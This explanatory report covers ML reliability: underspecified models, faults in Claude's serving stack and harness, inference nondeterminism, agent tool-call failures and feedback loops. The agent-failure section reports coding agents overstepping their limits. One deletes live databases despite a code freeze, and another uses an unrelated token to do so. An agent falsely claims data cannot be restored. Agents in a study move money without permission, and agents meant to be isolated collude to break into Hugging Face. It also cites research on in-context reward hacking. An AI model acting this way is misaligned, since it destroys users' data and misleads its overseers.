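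To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and other random parts of training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already been trained on about 300 million other pictures. They tested all the copies on ordinary held-out pictures, on versions with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

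| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would differ by about half a point on the ordinary test and 11 points on the pixelated one. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on damaged ones. BiT was much more accurate on all the tests, but its copies varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

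These numbers probably overstate the practical problem for image classifiers. The copies varied most on images so badly damaged that ResNet-50 misclassified about 80 per cent of them, and even the best copy would be too inaccurate to use. On ObjectNet, which is closer to normal use, the copies varied by only a fraction of a point.

In a more realistic example from medicine, D'Amour and colleagues used different random seeds to train ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly on the camera types used in training but varied more on a new type. A clinic that bought new cameras could therefore get better or worse results depending on the seed. The test on the new camera type used only 287 photographs, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the greater variation.

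In an experiment much like the income example, D'Amour and colleagues used British medical data to build 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so such models usually include just one variant from each group, and the 1,000 models differed in which ones they included. They were about equally accurate for people similar to those in the training data, who were mostly British. For other people, accuracy varied far more between models, and a model's rank in the first population was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

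Developers can test directly for each behaviour they need, such as accuracy on a new camera, and use the results to choose among models with equal scores on ordinary tests. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not make a model less accurate overall. However, developers must anticipate a change, such as a new camera, to test for it in advance.

### Do language-model systems have the same problems?

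Language models can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from scratch, then made 20 versions of each by training it further to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models had similar scores on this task but differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each occupation in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who looked only at the task scores would not know whether the chosen model relied heavily on gender.

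In a newer form of data dependency, many companies build products on a language model run by another company, which may update it without telling them. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, lists such updates as one way a system can change without its developers doing anything. The product's instructions and checks may suit the old model's behaviour, much as the lender's weight of 0.25 suited the faulty bank data. Bajaj considers the patterns from 2015 still relevant to language-model systems, but notes that the original list predates problems such as prompt injection.

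There is less evidence about how often this happens. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 30 people, nearly all of whom had worked on deployed machine-learning systems. When asked to choose the five main problems with models in use, 19 chose silent failure, in which a model gives wrong answers without warning. Seventeen chose "Out-of-distribution data (Training-serving skew)", an option that combines faults in a company's own software with changes in the outside world. In a separate question about integrating models into software, ten chose entanglement between several models. The survey covered machine learning in general, and the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online forums, so the results can't show how common these problems are in language-model systems.

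Bajaj collected 50 incidents, of which 36 could be verified from public sources and the rest were invented composites. Of the 36, 53 per cent were silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. That share depends heavily on what counts as an incident. One category consists of monitoring failures, which are silent by definition. Bajaj also describes the British Post Office's Horizon software as an AI failure, although it was a conventional accounting system.

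A recent example is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models with rewards. One step of the calculation needed a separate correction for each token, but a mistake in a single line replaced these corrections with their average over the whole sequence. According to Bajaj, the loss kept falling and the models appeared to improve, so the usual measurements did not reveal the problem. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the published description of the method.

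## Faults in the software that runs a model

After training, a language model's weights stay fixed until its developer releases a new version. Its answers can still get worse overnight, because they also depend on the serving stack and the harness, which engineers change often. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for the harnesses of five coding agents. They note that when an update makes an agent worse, users usually blame the model.

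### From request to reply

A large provider runs many copies of a model on many servers, and a router sends each request to one server. The servers may differ in their chips or in how much text they can accept, so the router has to pick a suitable one. It may then send the rest of the conversation to the same server.

The server runs the model on the request and gets a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software converts these scores into probabilities:

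pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how varied the output is. As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. The software therefore picks the most likely token at "temperature zero".

At higher temperatures, the server draws a token at random, usually after removing the unlikely ones. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. If four tokens have probabilities of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5 per cent, a threshold of 99 per cent keeps the first three. The server adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

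The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to supply all the context each time, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, earlier messages, tool results and often the model's own earlier reasoning. A coding agent may send dozens of requests for one task, and the model has to work without anything the harness leaves out.

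### Three faults in Claude's serving stack

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traced the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time.

On 5 August the router began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to handle a million tokens of text. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic balanced the load between servers raised the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

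A fault in a small share of requests can affect many users. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going wrong, someone who sent 50 would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one bad answer. In practice the router tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some users got a series of bad answers while others had no problems.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced another fault, a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

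Engineers first noticed the remaining fault in December 2024, when they found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The models calculated probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. But to save time, the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, made the chip do some of the later steps in 32 bits.

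A simplified example shows how mixing 16-bit and 32-bit formats can lose a token. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.3993 and token B 0.3990. Near 0.4, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 1/512, so it stores both as 0.3984. The two tokens tie if every step uses 16 bits, and A ranks higher if every step uses 32 bits. But if one step rounds A to 0.3984 and another leaves B at 0.3990, B ranks higher and the software drops A, the most likely token.

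In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove this mismatch. They also removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it, but it had been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut should only risk errors among the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

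This was another case of entanglement, since repairing one part exposed a fault in another. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company switched to an exact method, which slowed the servers less than it once had.

### Answers that depend on other people's requests

Batch size can change a model's output even when the code has no bugs. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together as a batch. The model computes long sums, and because the computer rounds after each addition, the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The fastest way to divide up these sums depends on the batch size, so a request can get slightly different scores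 when the server is busy.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this code took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

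The number format makes a large difference. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's preferred next token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning model on two sets of maths problems under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The table shows how many token choices changed in the first experiment and the standard deviation of the scores, in percentage points, in the second.

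| Number format | Choices changed, out of 32,640 (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | Spread of AIME scores (Yuan and colleagues) | Spread of MATH500 scores (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 320 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| 16-bit, with more digits and a smaller range | 45 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| 32-bit | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The nine-point spread is large partly because the AIME test has only 30 problems, each worth more than three points. On the larger MATH500 test the spread was about one point. Using 32 bits throughout nearly removes the variation, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time.

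Rounding changes individual answers much more than it changes average scores. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in the two 16-bit formats, and between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and task. Many of the differences were harmless. Only 26.2 per cent of the programs written by Qwen2.5-3B matched token for token, but 97.6 per cent of the pairs had the same test result. But on school maths problems, 19 per cent of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

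This variation makes real faults harder to find, because an engineer who repeats a user's request may get a different answer for harmless reasons. Tests can also miss the variation if they use texts of only one length. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but on texts of 384 tokens some batch sizes changed the gap between the two highest scores at more than half of the steps.

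### Three changes to Claude Code

Users complained about Claude Code in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, said the models and the serving stack were working properly and traced the complaints to three changes in the product around them.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen. The change was a deliberate trade-off, since internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

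On 26 March, an attempt by Anthropic to save computation went wrong. A provider can cache a partly processed copy of a recent conversation so that the next request needs less computation. After a long enough break, the server discards that copy and has to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that work, Anthropic decided that the harness would delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness also deleted it on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning.

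The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. It repeated itself and used tools in odd ways. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more detail, 100 words in a final answer. It had found no harm in several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. It did not report the size of the test or a margin of error, and a drop on one of several evaluations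 is weak evidence of how much the limit affected users.

Some outside evidence supports the complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Both the lower effort and the lost reasoning could have caused this shift, and session logs alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

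Ben Sghaier and colleagues isolated the effect of the harness in another coding agent, Qwen Code, by running 35 successive releases with the same model on 50 real software bugs, twice for each release. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23 to 39 per cent, with no significant trend. Some of that range is due to chance. The two runs gave different results about 12 per cent of the time, which alone would spread 35 scores over roughly ten percentage points.

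The increase in token use is clearer. The first nine releases averaged 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest ones used 668,000. One release used 52 per cent more tokens than the previous day's release but fixed the same share of bugs. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presented tool results to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code worked but not how the agent behaved.

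### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly, but only 40 per cent of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls from 80 to 79.7 per cent, and only a very large test could detect the drop. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that checks only final answers may miss them.

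In both years several faults overlapped and affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like normal variation. In 2025 privacy controls hindered the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations in which Claude had performed badly. In 2026 too few staff were using the public version of Claude Code, and two unrelated changes made the cache bug hard to reproduce. That bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and internal use.

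Anthropic called the long-idle sessions that triggered the bug a corner case. In a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the developer Willison (2026) estimated that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones. If many users work this way, tests that use only new sessions miss much of normal use.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. Evaluations that sent requests straight to the model would not have caught the 2026 faults, which were in the harness. After those faults, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. It also decided to give its automated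 code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. Given that context, Opus 4.7 found the cache bug when reviewing the original code changes, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### What other companies have disclosed

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported several small problems and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. When a conversation grew too long, the harness had the model summarise it and start again from the summary, and performance fell as the number of summaries rose. A sampling bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which the team believed affected less than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

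The investigation seems to have missed at least one fault, which gave commands run by Codex different environment settings from those in the user's own terminal. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces the fault to a release of 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Fitch reported it to the project on 8 January 2026, and explains that the software gave no obvious error message and that the fault appeared only in release versions and on certain set-ups.

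A company's explanation may also be incomplete. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed a code update that was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", according to a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the update added an outdated instruction to the system prompt, which led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones.

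Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably also played a role. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same model with and without each instruction, as Anthropic did with its length limit.

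Some faults get only a brief public notice. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records that on 14 August an OpenAI model intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers for about ten hours. Outages are easier to recognise because users see error messages instead of poor answers.

The public record depends on which companies investigate complaints and publish what they find, so Anthropic's unusually detailed accounts don't mean its software is less reliable than its competitors'. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps when the code is open, as Fitch did for Codex. Open code also let Ben Sghaier and colleagues rerun old releases of Qwen Code, but they had to leave out Claude Code because its source code wasn't public.

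## When a model's output becomes an action

A language model only produces text, but an agent's harness can treat some of that text as a command and carry it out. A wrong answer can then lead to a wrong payment or a deleted file.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €480. The model picks one of the tools the harness has described to it and writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments. Here the arguments are the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number. A typical fault at this step is a wrong argument, such as €4,800 instead of €480.

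A small error in a command's argument can do a lot of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the tilde normally stands for that directory. Loosely worded requests can cause similar damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searched for harmless requests that led agents to do damage, and analysed 437 that did so with Claude Haiku 4.5. Forty-one of these were requests to copy or synchronise files, where the agent might clear the destination first or move the files instead of copying them.

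The harness then parses the request, checking that the tool exists and that each argument has the right form. This would catch a missing account number, but €4,800 is a valid amount.

Permission checks come next. The harness may ask the user to approve the payment, and the bank checks the agent's credential, usually a token that works like a password. The usual fault is that the token allows far more than the task requires. A token limited to payments of up to €500 to known suppliers would have prevented the mistaken payment.

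The bank's program then makes the payment, and the harness gives the model text describing the result. This text is the model's only information about the result. If the connection fails after the bank has paid but before its reply arrives, the model receives a message that the request timed out. It may then repeat the request and pay the supplier twice. Programmers can prevent this by attaching a unique number to each payment so that the bank recognises a repeat, but the second request has to carry the same number as the first.

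A message reporting success can also be wrong. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests agents by running a tool normally and then replacing its result with a plausible false one, such as an out-of-date summary or a figure in the wrong units. The tool has run and the format is correct, so a check for error messages does not detect the false result.

People also misread such results. Railway, which hosts databases and other software, keeps some deleted storage volumes for 48 hours in case the customer wants them back. One customer, meirelon, saw a deleted volume still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). Repeating a deletion does no harm, but repeating a payment because of the same misunderstanding could be expensive.

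### How errors compound

If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ, as with an attack that has to hide a road sign in every video frame. With 20 steps at 99 per cent reliability, that chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Zhong and colleagues note that a session can run to hundreds of steps.

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 succeed | All 200 succeed |
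|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable becomes 99.5 per cent reliable if it corrects half its errors. Correction is easiest when something signals the error, as a failed test does for a programmer. In 68 per cent of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened. The share among all mistakes is probably lower, since few people report an error that the agent fixed at once.

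The steps aren't independent either. An agent that confuses two databases early on will probably get every later step that involves them wrong. When errors cluster like this, more tasks finish without any error than the formula predicts, but a failed task may contain a series of mistakes that are consistent with one another. The formula also doesn't account for how much harm each failure does. Most failed steps waste a little time, but a single one can delete a company's records.

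### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a Replit agent. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, it ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, including eleven times in capital letters.

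The test and live versions of the application shared one database, which SaaStr had not realised, so work on the test version could destroy live data. The code freeze was only an instruction to the model, and Replit's platform had no way to enforce it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which was false. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025) and announced separate databases for testing and live use.

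On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command to the cloud provider Railway, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

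Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface that other programs use, deleted data immediately. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but accepted that the company had not made the choice obvious.

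The next day, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment histories and emails. Railway later recovered the full database from its own systems.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be right, but the model generated the explanation afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the log of commands. The Replit agent's statement about recovery shows that an agent's own account can be unreliable.

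Zhong and colleagues counted the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports and the harness in 218, with many reports in both groups. Most of the reports came from complaints on the software site GitHub, so they show how accidents happen but not how often. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of cases involved some permanent loss.

### Loops within a single task

An agent's actions change the files, accounts and messages that it reads next. If it writes a false note in a log, for example, it may later treat that note as fact. A mistake can therefore affect the agent's later actions without any retraining.

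A loop of this kind took down the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community for people who work with data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* dates the accident to 26 February 2026. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of the ones it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the list on the old one, so Terraform began creating roughly a hundred resources when only five or six were needed. He had turned off permission prompts, so the work had started before he could react. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new resources.

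Grigorev describes what happened next in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He copied over an archive containing the old list, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder, so Terraform's list now described the live platform. The agent then suggested removing everything on the list with one command, since deleting items individually was tedious. Grigorev agreed, unaware that the list had changed.

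The command worked as designed, but because it ran after the agent had unpacked the archive, it removed the live database and its automatic backups instead of only leftovers. Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy and took about a day to make it available. Grigorev does not blame the agent, which had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate.

Pan, Jones and colleagues studied such loops experimentally in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote Twitter posts to make them more engaging, and could see its earlier drafts as it did so. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another experiment, agents received simulated error messages. An agent told that it lacked the funds to pay a bill, for instance, might move money from another account without permission. The models in these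 experiments are now several generations old.

Later work suggests that having the right information does not reliably break the loop. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) presents 365 tasks in which somebody tells an agent that its finished, correct work is wrong. In one case, after such a message, the agent found no replacement for a website's security certificate and noted that disconnecting the existing one would disable secure connections. It disconnected the certificate anyway and caused an outage.

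### Automated systems that react to each other

An agent's environment may also contain other programs that respond to what it does, and even simple pricing rules can cause trouble when they interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because the second seller did not own a copy and planned to buy one from the first.

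Each full round multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27. At that rate, a $50 price passes $20 million after 55 rounds. The higher price reached about $23.7 million before somebody intervened. Neither program malfunctioned, and neither rule would have caused a problem if a person had set the other price.

Such effects are harder to trace when the link between programs is less visible than a price. In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical database program that relies on an outdated estimate and chooses a slow way to answer a query. A scheduling program detects the delay but not its cause. A proof that each program performs well alone does not automatically apply to the two together.

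Agents can also cooperate in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated during a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August report for the evaluator METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026).

### Remedies and their costs

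The most dependable protection is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A token limited to web addresses would have saved PocketOS's database, whatever the model did. Written instructions are less dependable. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an explicit instruction, and 28 in which the harness had removed the instruction from the model's context while shortening a long conversation.

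To limit access, somebody has to work out in advance what a task needs, and a limit that is too tight stops useful work. Sandboxes, which restrict the files a command can reach, sometimes block ordinary jobs such as running a project's tests. The harness then gives the user the option to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these interruptions people turn the sandbox off. Grigorev thinks a larger team should use separate cloud accounts for testing and live systems, but he works alone and kept a single account to avoid the extra administration.

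Confirming actions takes time and attention. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and the user spends ten seconds on each, approving them takes 33 minutes. Many people stop reading the requests and approve everything. Even careful readers can misjudge a request, because it usually shows the command and not its effects. Grigorev approved the command that deleted his platform, and a second request would have made little difference unless it had listed the live database among the things to be deleted.

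Confirmation therefore makes more sense for a few dangerous actions. Crane wants the person to type the volume's name or approve the deletion through a separate channel, so that an agent cannot confirm its own request. Railway has a command for deleting files that does not run for an AI agent and requires a person.

A staging copy lets an agent make mistakes on data that nobody depends on. The live system is still at risk if the agent can reach it from the copy, as PocketOS's agent could. A copy also differs from the original. Replit warns that its test and live databases have different storage limits and handle connections differently, so a change that works in testing may still fail when it goes live.

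Making actions reversible interrupts the work much less. By 1 May 2026 Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions through its API. The agent can proceed at once, and the customer has two days to notice a mistake. The main drawbacks are storage and some confusion, as meirelon found. Backups have to survive the command that deletes the original, so Grigorev now exports his database every night to separate storage. But an undo period doesn't help with a leaked password or an email that somebody has already read.

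Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that combines several of these remedies. It holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots so that the agent can inspect and undo its work. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the agent's goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the same as without it, and asked the user fewer questions.

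Eleven tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate. The protection also covers only files on the user's own machine, so it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted a database on another company's servers.

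## When predictions change what they predict

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts when people act on it. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will struggle to repay a loan, the bank may approve it at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments then make default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the bank records a correct prediction and adds the case to the data for its next model, although the higher rate may have caused the default.

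### Five kinds of loop

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops into five kinds, according to the part of the system that a decision affects. All five can occur in lending, sometimes at once.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
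| Individual | The person's real circumstances | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's income |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The lender learns about repayment only for loans it approved |
| Outcome | The result the model is trying to predict | A high interest rate pushes the borrower into default |

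The simulated lender that retrained on its own approvals had a model loop, as do police who record crime only where they patrol. An outcome loop requires the lender to reuse the outcome, for example in retraining. Otherwise the high interest rate harms the borrower but does not affect later predictions.

Individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. Someone who opens several credit lines to improve their credit score changes their credit record but not their ability to repay. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically like this.

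Different kinds of loop can produce different kinds of bias. Sampling and model loops can leave a group out of the data. Feature and outcome loops can make the recorded facts a worse guide to what the lender wants to know. After an individual loop, even if the data are accurate, they describe a disadvantage that earlier decisions helped to create.

Feedback loops can reduce bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one simulation, users left if they did not receive a certain recommendation, newcomers tended to join the larger group, and one group shrank from 504 users to 89. In another, the platform's records initially understated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New data on what these users clicked gradually removed the error.

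### A biased label without a loop

A system can be badly biased without a feedback loop, as a widely used American health-care algorithm shows. Health systems used its risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

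The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients received lower scores. They made up 17.7 per cent of the patients who qualified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5 per cent without the bias.

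Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A developer who tested the algorithm only against costs would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the choice of label and would have existed even without retraining.

Retraining the model could add a feedback loop. If the programme increased spending on the patients it enrolled, later data would make the groups' needs look even further apart. But such programmes aim to reduce costs, and if they succeeded, enrolled patients would look less needy when the model was next retrained, and the gap might narrow. The study provides evidence that the label was biased, but not that either loop occurred.

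The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which greatly reduced the bias. But a better label alone would not stop a loop in which decisions keep changing who appears in the data or what happens to them.

### Retraining on data that respond to the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) developed a general theory of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. If θ stands for a model's adjustable numbers, the distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that appears once that model is in use. Ordinary learning theory assumes that this distribution is the same for every model.

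A model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Each case z includes both the facts about a person and the outcome. Changing θ changes the predictions and the cases together, which makes the performative risk hard to minimise. In practice developers usually just retrain, so that each model is the best one for the data its predecessor produced:

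θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its deployment returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Suppose a model makes one forecast, θ, of a price that buyers partly adjust to the forecast, so that the average price is 10 + εθ. With squared loss, the best forecast is the average, and retraining gives

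θₜ₊₁ = 10 + εθₜ

If ε is 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, the next forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 produces an average price of 20, so it is stable. If ε is 1.1, the forecasts are 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and they keep growing because each correction changes the price by more than the error it was meant to remove.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-jointly smooth, and

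ε < γ/β

In this theory, ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model, unlike the ε that limits changes to a picture. The distributions that two models produce can differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the cases must move to turn one distribution into the other.

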